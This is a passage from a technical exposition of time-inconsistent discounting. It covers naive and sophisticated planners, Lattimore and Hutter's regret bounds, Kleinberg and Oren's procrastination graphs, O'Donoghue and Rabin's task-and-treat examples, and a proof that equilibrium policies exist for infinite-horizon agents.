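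For the geometric agent at age 1, collecting at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, and collecting later is worth less, so it plans to collect at step 3. Like any geometric agent, it keeps to its plan. At age 3, collecting immediately is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.72, so it collects.

A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only two steps ahead also collects at step 3, so a short horizon alone doesn't trap an agent in this game. The constant-horizon agent goes wrong because it doesn't discount the next step at all, which makes even a tiny gain worth waiting for.

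The quasi-hyperbolic agent makes the opposite mistake. At age 1 it can collect 0.5 immediately, but collecting at step 7 is worth 0.543 to it, so it waits. At age 2 it can collect 2/3 immediately, and its old plan is now worth 0.554, so it collects. By its weights at age 1, 2/3 at step 2 is worth only 0.457, so it would have done better to take the 0.5 at once.

### Regret, and whose standard it uses

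Lattimore and Hutter use regret to measure how much an agent loses by changing plans. Regret is the value of the agent's best plan at age 1 minus the value of what it actually does, both calculated with its weights at age 1. The quasi-hyperbolic agent's regret is 0.543 − 0.457, or about 0.085. The constant-horizon agent with H = 2 expected 2/3 and received nothing, so its regret is 2/3. With H = 100, its regret would be 100/101.

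This measure evaluates outcomes by the first self's weights. When the hyperbolic agent planned to wait for 110 and then took 100, it lost 15.3 − 14.3 = 1.0 by those weights. By the weights it had when it took the money, it gained 100 − 91.7 = 8.3. In the endless waiting game, the choice of weights hardly matters, because every self could have collected but receives nothing.

An inconsistent agent can also have very little regret. The hyperbolic agent that divided 100 units of food over three steps moved only 3 units from the last step to the second. Its first self loses about 0.008, as much as if the agent had started with 0.44 fewer units.

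### A limit on regret

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in a computer's geometric weights, could have large effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, their continuity theorem bounds the first self's regret by how much the weights change from one age to the next.

Let Δ(k,k+1) be the distance between the rows for ages k and k+1, defined as the sum of the absolute differences between their weights for all steps from k+1 on. Choose a small number ε, and let t be the first step from which no policy can expect to earn more than ε by the weights of age 1. Then

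regret ≤ ε + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(t−1,t)

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 version also added the distance between the rows for ages 1 and t, a term that the journal version drops. One step of the journal version's proof is faulty, because it applies the limit ε to the weights of age t, although t was chosen using the weights of age 1. But a slightly different argument proves the theorem.

For each age k, let P(k) be the policy of acting naively until step k and then following the plan made at age k from then on. P(1) is the first self's best plan, and P(t) matches the naive policy until step t. Switching from P(k) to P(k+1) cannot reduce value under the weights of age k+1, because the agent uses those weights to choose its new plan. The first self can lose from the switch only to the extent that its weights differ from those of age k+1.

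This difference is the sum of the differences between each pair of neighbouring rows from age 1 to age k+1. When we add up the losses from every change of plan, we multiply the difference between rows j and j+1 by the difference between the rewards of P(j) and those of P(t). The rewards differ by at most 1 at any step, so each difference between rows counts only once. From step t on, the first self can lose at most ε.

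### Looking only N steps ahead

A computer often cannot search the whole future, so it may stop after N steps. Suppose an agent gives step t a weight of 0.9^t at every age, but ignores anything N or more steps away. The cut-off is all that makes it time-inconsistent. Each time the agent gets a step older, it starts to count one new step and no other weight changes, so the distance between the rows for ages k and k+1 is 0.9^(k+N).

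The first row has no weight after step N, so ε can be zero, and the limit on regret is

0.9^(N+1) + 0.9^(N+2) + … + 0.9^(2N)

This limit is about 2 for N = 10, about 0.05 for N = 50, and about 0.0002 for N = 100. A reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 9 by the full weights, so with N = 50 the agent loses little by changing its plans. These figures measure regret by the shortened first row. Using the full weights would also count the rewards that this row ignores, which adds at most another 0.05 when N is 50.

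### How close regret can come to the limit

Lattimore and Hutter construct an example in which regret almost reaches the limit. In one version, the agent moves along a main road that gives no reward. At any step from 2 to 11, it can turn off onto a side road that gives a reward of almost 1 at every step up to step 11. The reward per step is 0.99 on the side road at step 2, 0.9999 on the one at step 3, and slightly higher on each later one.

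At each age up to 10, the agent ignores the present step and gives full weight to every later step up to step 11. At age 1 it plans to turn off at step 2 and receive ten rewards of 0.99, worth 9.9 in total. At step 2, it no longer cares about the immediate reward. If it turned off one step later, it would lose only that reward and receive slightly more afterwards, so it stays on the main road. It reasons the same way at each later step. At age 11 it cares only about step 12, where the main road gives a reward of 0.01.

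The first self gives that last reward no weight, so its regret is the full 9.9, while the sum of the distances is 10.02. This means no formula based only on these distances could give a much lower limit on regret that holds for every agent and environment. But few agents care about everything except the present, so the example doesn't show how much regret is typical.

### The scaling problem

Multiplying a row by a positive number leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but it changes the distances in the theorem. If we write geometric weights relative to the present, as 1, γ, γ² and so on at every age, the distance between neighbouring rows is

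(1 − γ) + (γ − γ²) + (γ² − γ³) + … = 1

This agent never changes its plan and has no regret, yet the limit grows by 1 with every step. The same cancellation gives a distance of 1 for every sliding function that starts at 1 and falls to zero without ever increasing. In this form, the theorem cannot distinguish the geometric agent from the constant-horizon agent that never collects.

The remedy is to rescale each later row to match the one before it as closely as possible, and then measure the distances. The first row must stay as it is, because it measures the regret. Multiplying the geometric row for age k by γ^(k−1) makes all the distances zero.

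Rescaling also gives an upper bound on regret when the weights are almost geometric. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.96 and δ = 0.98, multiplying the row for each age k by δ^(k−1) makes neighbouring rows differ only at step k+1, by (1 − β)·δ^k. Over an endless life, these differences add up to 0.04 × 49 = 1.96. The largest possible total, from a reward of 1 at every step, is about 48, so the agent's regret is at most about 4 percent of that. With β = 0.7, the bound is 14.7 out of 35.3.

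Rescaling doesn't help with hyperbolic weights. The later weights in neighbouring rows are almost equal, and each row has an infinite sum, so multiplying a row by anything other than 1 makes the distance infinite. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for the hyperbolic agent, even though that agent had no regret in the waiting game with κ = 0.2.

### Procrastination as a path through a graph

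*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models a naive agent that has to complete a task at the lowest cost. The task is a graph whose points are stages and whose links each have a cost. The agent counts the cost of its next link in full and multiplies all later costs by β, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1. It takes the first link of the path that seems to have the lowest total cost, then compares the remaining paths again from the next point.

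In their small example, an agent with β = 1/2 has to get from s to t.

| Path | Costs of the links | True total | As it looks from s | Remaining cost as it looks from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | |
| s–c–d–t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s–c–e–t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets off for c, intending to continue through d. At c, the path through e begins with a lower-cost link, so the agent takes it, for a total cost of 26. The lowest-cost path totals 20. The first self saw the path through d as costing 16 and the path through e as costing 17, so by its weights the regret is only 1. Kleinberg and Oren instead compare true costs, in which every link has equal weight.

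The model generalises George Akerlof's story about repeatedly putting off sending a parcel. Suppose sending it takes an effort of 10 and each day of delay brings a loss of 1. With β = 0.9, sending it today feels like an effort of 10/0.9, or about 11.1, while sending it tomorrow feels like 11, the effort plus one day's loss. The agent therefore postpones the job every day. After 100 days it has lost 100, although each postponement seemed to save only about 0.1.

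The loss is much larger if the job itself grows. Suppose postponing costs nothing, but finishing costs 1 at first and each postponement multiplies that cost by 1.5. To an agent with β = 1/2, finishing next time always seems to cost 0.75 times as much as finishing now, so it keeps postponing. If it must finish after 20 postponements, the job costs it about 3,325 instead of 1. In general, the ratio between the agent's cost and the lowest possible cost can grow exponentially with the number of points in the graph.

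Even a slight bias can have this effect over a longer time. An agent with β = 0.96 postpones a job whose cost rises by 4 percent per step, and when it does the job after 100 steps, the cost is about 50 times the original. This is consistent with the continuity theorem because the theorem's unit of regret is the largest reward or cost possible at a single step. If the final cost is 1, the original cost was 0.02, so the agent has lost less than one unit.

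Kleinberg and Oren also prove that exponentially growing losses always involve a fan, which is a chain of points that each have their own link to a common endpoint, like repeated chances to finish now or postpone. Any graph with such a loss contains a large fan once we ignore some links and merge some groups of connected points. This is because the lowest possible remaining cost can rise by a factor of at most 1/β with each move. To reach a very high cost, the agent must therefore pass through many intermediate levels, and from the last point at each level a separate route leads to the endpoint.

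An agent that is free to quit can also waste its early effort. In another of their examples, β is 1/2 and a task has two steps, costing 1 and then 4, with a reward of 7 at the end. At first the agent halves the second cost and the reward, so it compares a total cost of 1 + 2 = 3 with a reward of 3.5 and begins. After the first step, it no longer halves the cost of 4 but still values the reward at 3.5, so it gives up.

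Removing an option can help such an agent. Kleinberg and Oren imagine a student with β = 1/2 who must finish two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and passing the course is worth 16. In the second week, with neither project done, she counts the effort of doing one now and one later as 4 + 2 = 6, and that of leaving both to the last week as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. She postpones both, then drops out in the last week because the effort of 9 exceeds the 8 at which she values the reward. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course. A naive student would see no need to ask for this deadline, since she expects to finish anyway.

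*Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes versions of the model in which the bias changes randomly, the agent misjudges its own bias, or past costs influence its plans. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how someone else can make limited changes to the graph so that the agent completes particular parts of the task.

### Simulated agents

The agent that Lamont and colleagues simulated in 2017, which chose between a reward of 4 at once and 1,000 after six steps, was a naive planner. At every step it searched up to ten steps ahead by sampling 10,000 possible futures. The researchers read its current plan from the search and recorded an inconsistency whenever its next action differed from that plan.

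They tried hyperbolic weights with κ from 1.0 to 3.0. Below 1.8, the agent always worked for the 1,000. Above 1.8, it always took the 4. (The longer version of the paper swaps these ranges by mistake.) At exactly 1.8, it planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then work for the 1,000. It never started working, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent with the plan it had made one step earlier.

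At κ = 1.8, an exact planner with the same ten-step horizon would start work immediately. Doing so brings the 1,000 after five steps, making it worth 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 89. The exact planner would begin to procrastinate only when κ was about 8, so the search must have undervalued the distant reward. It must also have done so for the geometric agent with γ = 0.4, which took the 4 every time even though starting work was worth 10.2 and waiting one step was worth 8.1.

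Lamont and colleagues also tested the time-consistent weights t^(−1.01), using a seven-step search and 100,000 samples, and recorded no inconsistencies. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally worked only for the large one. It earned 15,412 in 200 steps. The researchers attributed the change in behavior to the agent's growing horizon, but under the exact weights, working for the large reward of 1,000 was already better at step 1, worth about 164 against 144 for the small one. The simulations show that a naive planner can procrastinate forever, but they are poor evidence of which weights cause this.

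Later researchers built agents that learn. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) approximated hyperbolic weights by learning values for several geometric discount factors at once and combining them. Agents that learned over several horizons often outperformed a strong existing agent, whether or not they acted on hyperbolic weights. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) developed a theory for continuous time, including a way to estimate an agent's discount function from its decisions.

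Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that the objective of Fedus and colleagues' agent starts afresh at every step, as a naive agent's does. Their own agent keeps the hyperbolic weights it had at the start of the game by shifting weight towards the higher discount factors as time passes, using the same formula as an agent that learns from its survival. It did better than the inconsistent version in 39 of 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The improvement was 18 percent in the median game and 40 percent on average.

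The advantage remained when Moghimi and colleagues also gave the inconsistent agent the elapsed time, so access to that information does not fully explain it. But some of the improvement may come from frozen hyperbolic weights making an agent more farsighted as time passes, rather than from consistency itself.

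## The agent that plans around its later selves

A naive agent loses by counting on its later selves to carry out plans that they will drop. An agent that knows how its weights will change can instead look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning. This is for agents that cannot bind their later selves. Strotz thought that agents who could bind them would always prefer to do so if the future were certain.

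### Solving from the last step backwards

To find such a plan, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's selves as players in a game, one for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but uses its own row of weights to value the rewards of all remaining steps.

A game of three steps illustrates this. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4, which ends the game, or take a reward of 1 and go on. If it goes on, it chooses at step 2 between a reward of 3, which ends the game, and a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 3 at step 3. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, while the second self gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1.

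| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | |
| 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The first self most wants to receive 1, 1, 3, which it values at 9. A naive agent therefore goes on, but at step 2 it takes the 3, which leaves the first self with a value of only 5. A sophisticated agent first works out that its second self will take the 3. Going on is therefore worth 5, so it takes the 4 instead, for a value of 8. Its regret is 1, compared with 4 for the naive agent.

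This method is called backward induction. The agent works out what its last self would do after every possible history and treats those choices as fixed. It then works out the best choices for the self before that, and so on back to step 1. The result is an equilibrium policy, meaning that no self, after any history, could gain by changing only its own action. Game theorists call it a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and a version of Kuhn's theorem guarantees that backward induction finds one in every finite game. The condition must hold even after histories that never occur, because what a self would do then can affect earlier choices. In this example, the second self never gets to choose, but the first self takes the 4 only because of what the second self would have done.

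For a time-consistent agent, the equilibrium policy, the naive policy and the best plan at age 1 all have the same value. When life has no last step, there is no last self to reason backward from, so proving that an equilibrium policy exists takes a different argument.

### A task and a treat

Foresight does not always help. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares agents that must do a task exactly once within a fixed number of weeks. Each week, an agent can only decide whether to do the task now, and if it waits until the last week, it must do the task then. In the paper's examples, the limit is four weeks and the inconsistent agents are quasi-hyperbolic with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so they give everything after the current week half the weight they would give it now.

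In the first example, which the blog post *Getting rational now or later* retells, a person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's movie. The movies get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it. In the other example there is no report, but the person has a coupon for only one of the four movies.

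| Agent | Writes the report | Sees the movie |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Week 1, cost 3 | Week 4, worth 13 |
| Naive | Week 4, cost 13 | Week 3, worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, cost 5 | Week 1, worth 3 |

The naive agent keeps putting off the report because half of next week's cost is always less than this week's: 2.5 against 3, then 4 against 5, then 6.5 against 8.

The sophisticated agent knows that it would also put off the report in week 3. In week 2, waiting therefore means writing the report in week 4, which feels like 6.5 units of effort, so it prefers to spend 5 units writing it now. In week 1, it can rely on its week-2 self to write the report, so it waits a week.

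With the movies, the naive agent waits in weeks 1 and 2 because it expects to see the best one, which feels worth 6.5. In week 3 it takes the 8 instead. The sophisticated agent foresees this. It knows that if it skipped the movie worth 5 in week 2, it would end up seeing the one worth 8, which feels like 4 in week 2, so it would go in week 2. Skipping the movie worth 3 in week 1 would therefore mean seeing the one worth 5, which feels like 2.5, so it goes in week 1 and sees the worst movie. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Each player expects the other not to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

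In both examples, foresight makes the agent act sooner. A naive agent compares acting now with acting on the best later date, while a sophisticated agent compares it with acting on the later date it will actually choose, which cannot be better. So whenever a naive agent would act, a sophisticated agent with the same weights would too. Agents that overvalue the present tend to do unpleasant things too late and pleasant things too soon, so foresight corrects the first mistake but worsens the second.

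By the first self's weights, the sophisticated agent writes the report at the best time, since a cost of 5 next week counts as 2.5, the lowest of the four. But it does worse than the naive agent with the movie, seeing one worth 3 to the first self instead of one worth 8/2 = 4. The first self is still right not to wait, because its next self would take the movie worth 5, which is worth only 2.5 to the first self, though it could have done better if its later selves had been naive.

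A sophisticated agent may even do an unpleasant task before a time-consistent agent would. Suppose doing a task in week 1, 2 or 3 involves 2, 7 or 12 units of discomfort and later brings a reward of 10, 16 or 16 units. A time-consistent agent does it in week 2, for a net gain of 9. A sophisticated agent with β = 1/2 knows that in week 2 it would put the task off again, because waiting would feel worth (16 − 12)/2 = 2 and doing it then only 16/2 − 7 = 1. It therefore does the task in week 1, for a net gain of 8. A naive agent does it in week 3, for a net gain of 4.

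### A slight bias over many weeks

Even a slight bias can greatly harm a naive agent when costs are immediate, as in Kleinberg and Oren's model. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it can also greatly harm a sophisticated agent when rewards are immediate. For example, suppose β is 0.9 and there are 20 weeks. The cost of a task, or the value of a treat, starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent a week, reaching 6.12 in week 20.

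| Agent | Task | Treat |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Week 1, cost 1 | Week 20, worth 6.12 |
| Naive | Week 20, cost 6.12 | Week 19, worth 5.56 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, cost 1.10 | Week 1, worth 1 |

Waiting one week multiplies the amount by 1.1 and the bias multiplies it by 0.9, so next week's amount feels like 0.99 times the present one. Because this factor is just below 1, the naive agent puts off the task every week, and the sophisticated agent prefers the treat now to the treat next week. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the treat in week 19 rather than wait, so it would also take it in week 18, and so on back to week 1.

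The sophisticated agent handles the task well because it won't wait two weeks, which would make the cost feel 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 times as high as acting now. It would therefore act in week 20, week 18 and every earlier even week, so in week 1 it waits only until week 2. The naive agent handles the treat well because it takes a treat only when it is worth at least 0.9 times the best one still to come, so it never loses more than 10 percent of the best treat's value.

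These comparisons weight every week equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend this as the long-run perspective, which is what a person would want for their future behaviour if no moment were especially close. They add that many of their comparisons don't depend on equal weighting, because every self agrees about which outcome is better.

### Eating a cake in three days

In the examples so far, the agent acts once. An agent that saves has to decide at every step how much to leave for its later selves. Suppose it has 100 units of cake to eat over three days, its reward each day is the logarithm of the amount it eats, and again β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On day 1 its weights for the three days are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so it plans to eat 50, 25 and 25 units. On day 2 its weights for the last two days are 1 and 1/2, so a naive agent revises the plan and splits the remaining 50 units into 33.3 and 16.7.

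A sophisticated agent knows on day 1 that its next self will eat two thirds of whatever is left. If it eats c units, the later days will bring 2(100 − c)/3 and (100 − c)/3. The value of eating c is then

ln c + ½ ln(2(100 − c)/3) + ½ ln((100 − c)/3) = ln c + ln(100 − c) + a constant

This is highest when c is 50. The sophisticated agent therefore eats 50, 33.3 and 16.7, the same amounts as the naive agent, but unlike the naive agent, it expected to do so from the start.

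When rewards are logarithmic, foresight doesn't change how much the agent saves, as in the earlier example with 100 units of food. To the first self, splitting its savings two to one instead of equally is as bad as losing 5.7 percent of them. This loss lowers the value of the savings by the same amount however much the agent saves, so foreseeing it gives the first self no reason to save more or less.

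### Strotz's tangent and Pollak's correction

Strotz proposed a simpler way to find the consistent plan, which is to replace the agent's discount function with the geometric one that falls at the same rate at delay zero. An agent with the geometric function never revises its plans.

Hyperbolic weights start to fall at the rate κ, so the exponential function tangent to them at t = 0 is e^(−κt). With κ = 0.2 per day, the exponential weight for a 30-day delay is 0.0025, while the hyperbolic weight is 0.14. By adopting the exponential, the agent would become consistent, but as impatient about the distant future as it is about the next moment.

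Strotz's derivation gives each self control over a very short interval but fixes the self's total consumption in it, so the self can only decide how to spread that total within the interval. As the interval shrinks, the only feature of the discount function that still matters is how steeply it falls at the start. A real saver also decides how much to leave for later, and that decision depends on the whole discount function.

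In a footnote, Strotz mentioned another version of the problem, in which each self chooses how much to consume in its own period, as in the cake example. He thought this version was more complex and less fruitful, and he had not finished working on it.

Strotz's method, applied to the cake, uses the discount factor between day 1 and day 2, which is 1/2, for every step. The weights become 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the agent eats 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3. Its later selves would follow this plan, since the second self wants to split whatever it receives two to one. But the first self does better by eating 50 and leaving the rest to be split two to one, which its later selves would also do.

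Pollak corrected Strotz in 1968. Encarnacion describes Pollak's method in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak let the agent reconsider its plan at a fixed number of dates. He first found the best path from the last date for every amount the agent might have left. He then worked back to the start, finding the best path from each earlier date given what the agent would do later. He let the number of dates grow without limit and assumed that the resulting paths converge.

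For logarithmic rewards, Pollak showed that the path obtained in this way is the naive path. Strotz's method gives a different path, so Pollak used this case as a counterexample to show that the method is not right in general. For example, if an agent with κ = 0.2 per day has a stock to consume over 30 days, the agent starts by consuming the stock at a rate of 10.3 percent a day on the naive path and 20 percent a day on Strotz's. Pollak did not show that naive and sophisticated agents behave alike for other kinds of reward.

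According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism, but Encarnacion did not. He argued that Pollak's method assumes something will restrict the agent's later choices, and that such a restriction amounts to precommitment, which makes consistent planning unnecessary. But nothing restricts the second self in the cake example. It eats 33.3 units because it wants to, and the first self only predicts this.

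Encarnacion prefers to keep Strotz's idea but choose a better geometric function, one that gives the present the same share of the total weight as the true function does. In the 30-day example, the discount rate is then about 9.7 percent a day, and consumption starts at 10.3 percent of the stock per day. After 15 days, the agent consumes 12.7 percent of the remaining stock per day under this plan, but its true weights imply 14.4 percent. The plan therefore works only for an agent that can adopt the new weights. Strotz believed that parents and social pressure teach many people to do something like this, though they sometimes lapse into splurges and binges.

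### Does foresight make people save more?

Groneck and colleagues show that people who know they overvalue the present may or may not save more than people who don't know it, depending on how strongly they resist uneven consumption. They measure this resistance by a number θ and let the reward from consuming c be c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or log c when θ is 1. The larger θ is, the more the person wants to consume similar amounts in every period. The table applies their formulas to the cake.

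| θ | Plan on day 1 | Naive agent eats | Sophisticated agent eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 66.7, 26.7, 6.7 | 69.0, 24.8, 6.2 |
| 1 | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 50, 33.3, 16.7 |
| 2 | 41.4, 29.3, 29.3 | 41.4, 34.3, 24.3 | 41.1, 34.5, 24.4 |

Groneck and colleagues prove that for lives of any finite length, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive agent when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when θ is below 1. The two shares are equal only if the agent will never change its mind. The shape of the discount function doesn't affect which agent saves more, so the result holds even for agents that undervalue the present.

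In the cake example, the second self's mistakes, as the first self judges them, have the same effect as losing a fixed percentage of the savings. The loss is 2.9 percent when θ = 2 and 10 percent when θ = 0.5. Only the sophisticated agent expects this loss. If its θ is high, it saves more so that its later selves will have enough, and if its θ is low, it eats more now because saving has become less worthwhile.

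Published estimates of θ lie on both sides of 1. Studies of consumption growth typically suggest about 2, while some financial models use 0.5. In Groneck and colleagues' simulation of a life of about 50 periods, the sophisticated agent with θ = 2 consumes 0.8 percent less than the naive one at the start and 1.4 percent more at the end. With θ = 0.5, the sophisticated agent consumes more at the start and less at the end, and the differences are much larger. A campaign to make people aware that they revise their plans could therefore lead some of them to save less.

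The proof requires each self to consume a share of its wealth that does not depend on how wealthy it is. Uncertain wages or limits on borrowing can violate this condition, because the amount one self leaves then affects the share the next one consumes. A sophisticated agent uses this influence, but a naive agent sees no reason to. With risky income in the last of three periods, the two agents can behave differently even when rewards are logarithmic.

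Foresight can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Hamaguchi and Tse, 2024) models a fund manager whose performance is assessed at regular intervals and who gambles to avoid a loss. A sophisticated manager takes more negatively skewed risks (those with a small chance of a very large loss) than a naive one. The sophisticated manager may borrow too much to invest when the fund is doing badly and invest too little when it is doing well.

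### Why no other discount function gives the same behaviour

A time-consistent agent with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 and logarithmic rewards would also eat 50, 33.3 and 16.7, a plan that *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls effectively consistent. But Lattimore and Hutter prove that planning around one's later selves is not, in general, the same as maximising a discounted sum with some other, fixed weights.

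In their proof, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two games that resemble the earlier three-step game. The games are as follows, apart from a small change to one reward.

| Choice | Rewards in the left game | Rewards in the right game |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 3.9 | 4 |
| Go on, then stop | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Go on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |

The first self has the weights 2, 1 and 2 as before, and the next self has the weights 3 and 1. In the left game, the next self would stop and take the 3, so going on is worth 5 to the first self. The first self therefore stops at once, which is worth 7.8. In the right game, stopping would be worth 3 × 1 = 3 to the next self, while going on would be worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The next self would therefore go on, so the first self would receive 1, 1 and 3 by going on. This is worth 9 to the first self, compared with 8 for stopping at once, so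 it goes on.

An agent that maximises a discounted sum with fixed weights could obtain 1, 1, 3 in either game. If it stops for 3.9 in the left game, it values 3.9 at least as highly as that stream. It must then value 4 even more and stop in the right game too. The only exception is an agent that gives all these rewards zero weight and so doesn't care what it does.

In Lattimore and Hutter's version, stopping at once gives a reward of 4 in both games. This leaves a small gap in the proof. An agent with fixed weights of 1, 1 and 2/3 would be indifferent between stopping at once and going on twice, so it might make the same choices as the sophisticated agent. Lowering one of the rewards to 3.9 closes the gap.

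The sophisticated agent behaves differently in the two games mainly because of a reward it never collects. In the left game, the 3 would tempt its next self, so the agent stops before reaching it. An agent with fixed weights would ignore an option it was never going to choose. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly find that some choices about when to act do not fit any time-consistent preferences, and that both naive and sophisticated agents can make such choices. An observer can therefore sometimes detect inconsistency even if the agent has no way to bind itself.

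### What the agent must know about itself

To use backward induction, an agent must know both its present weights and those it will have at every later age. Lattimore and Hutter assume it knows the whole table d(k,t) from the start. Each self must also expect the later selves to know the table and reason the same way.

In a particular game, the agent may need to know much less. In the original game of three steps, the second self gives step 2 a weight of 3 and takes the reward of 3 if its weight for step 3 is below 2. The first self therefore only needs to know whether that weight is below 2. If it is unsure and thinks the second self will go on with probability p, going on is worth 9p + 5(1 − p) to it. This is more than the sure 8 only if p is above 75 percent.

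In other games, a tiny error can remove the whole benefit of foresight. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people who know that they will overvalue the present but underestimate by how much. They think that most people have some foresight, since people sign up for savings clubs and alcohol clinics, but keep overestimating how much willpower they will have tomorrow.

Suppose the agent with the 20-week task has a β of 0.9 at every age but believes its later selves will have a β of 0.92. To those selves, waiting a week would make the cost feel 0.92 × 1.1 = 1.012 times as high, so the agent expects its next self to do the task immediately. To the present self, waiting a week makes the cost feel only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as high, so it leaves the task to the next self. The agent makes the same mistake every week and, like the naive agent, does the task in week 20 at a cost of 6.12, instead of in week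 2 at a cost of 1.10. With the treat, the same error helps the agent. It believes its later selves will hold out until week 20, so it waits until week 19 and gets 5.56 instead of 1.

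## Equilibrium policies when there is no last step

Backward induction starts with the last self, whose best action does not depend on anyone else's. An agent that may live forever has no last self, as Wei and Yong (2025) point out in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*. Each self's best action depends on what the next self will do, which depends on what the one after that will do, and so on without end.

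The method could start at some distant step and ignore everything after it. A time-consistent agent loses almost nothing if this cut-off is far enough away. But moving the cut-off by a single step can change what a time-inconsistent agent does today, however distant the cut-off is.

### The exact condition

Without a last step, an agent can still check whether a given policy is an equilibrium. Let V(t,π,h) be the value that the self at step t gives to following policy π after history h, using its own row of weights. Lattimore and Hutter call π an equilibrium policy if

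V(t,π,h) ≥ V(t,π′,h)

for every step t, every history h up to that step, and every policy π′ that differs from π only at step t. A self controls only its own action, so the condition does not consider changes that several selves would have to make together.

The condition does not say how to find such a policy, or whether one exists.

### Selves with infinitely many options

Consistent plans can fail to exist even when there is a last step. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari raised this problem in *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes Are Changing* (1973). In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer build on one of Peleg and Yaari's examples to show that Strotz's consistent planning may not be well defined when an agent has infinitely many options.

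Ties between options cause the problem. Suppose an agent with quasi-hyperbolic weights, β = 1/2 and δ = 1, chooses a reward x from 0 to 0.6 at step 1. At step 2 it can either take x again or wait for a reward of 1 at step 3. The second self values waiting at 1/2, so it waits if x is below 1/2, takes x if x is above 1/2, and is indifferent if x equals 1/2.

The first self values the whole stream at x + 1/2 if the second self waits and at 1.5x if it does not. It therefore wants x to be as large as possible without tempting the second self. If the second self waits when it is indifferent, the first self chooses x = 1/2, for a value of 1. If the second self takes x when it is indifferent, the first self has no best choice, because every x below 1/2 is worse than a slightly larger x that is still below 1/2.

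Letting the earlier self decide ties solves this example. With more than two selves, however, the earlier ones may disagree about how to settle a tie, and favouring one can leave another without a best choice. Peleg and Yaari therefore looked for an equilibrium among the selves, in which each tie can be settled in any way that leaves no self with a reason to deviate. Steven Goldman proved in *Consistent Plans* (1980) that equilibria exist under general conditions in saving problems like Strotz's.

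### A proof that an equilibrium exists

Lattimore and Hutter extended these results to agents with endless lives, random environments and discounting that changes with age. Not every endless game has an equilibrium, so their theorem needs three assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many actions and can make finitely many different observations.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the history and the action determine it exactly.
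- For each self, the most that any policy can still earn from step s on, by that self's weights, falls to zero as s increases.

The last assumption is the condition on M(t) that also guarantees a best plan.

The proof starts by setting all rewards after some step T to zero. Since nothing the agent does after step T matters, backward induction from step T gives a policy π(T) that is an equilibrium of the shortened game. With finitely many actions, every self has a best one, so the problem with ties does not arise.

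Repeating this for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an infinite sequence of policies. The sequence may not converge, but it has a subsequence that converges to a policy π, because the set of policies is compact when there are finitely many actions and observations. For any step s, the policies far enough along this subsequence match π exactly for the first s steps.

We still have to show that no self gains by deviating from π. Suppose the self at step t, after some history, considers a different action. Let π′ and π′(T) be π and π(T) with this one change. Choose a small ε > 0 and a step s so late that everything after it is worth at most ε to this self. Then take a policy π(T) from the converging part of the list that matches π up to step s and has T later than s.

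Write V for values in the full game and W for values in the shortened game. Then

V(π) ≥ V(π(T)) − ε ≥ W(π(T)) − ε ≥ W(π′(T)) − ε ≥ V(π′(T)) − 2ε ≥ V(π′) − 3ε

From left to right, the inequalities hold for these reasons:

- π and π(T) differ only after step s, so their values differ by at most ε.
- The full game has all the rewards of the shortened game and possibly more.
- π(T) is an equilibrium of the shortened game, so the deviation does not help there.
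- Restoring the rewards after step T adds at most ε.
- π′(T) and π′ differ only after step s.

Since ε can be as small as we like, V(π) is at least V(π′), and the deviation brings no gain.

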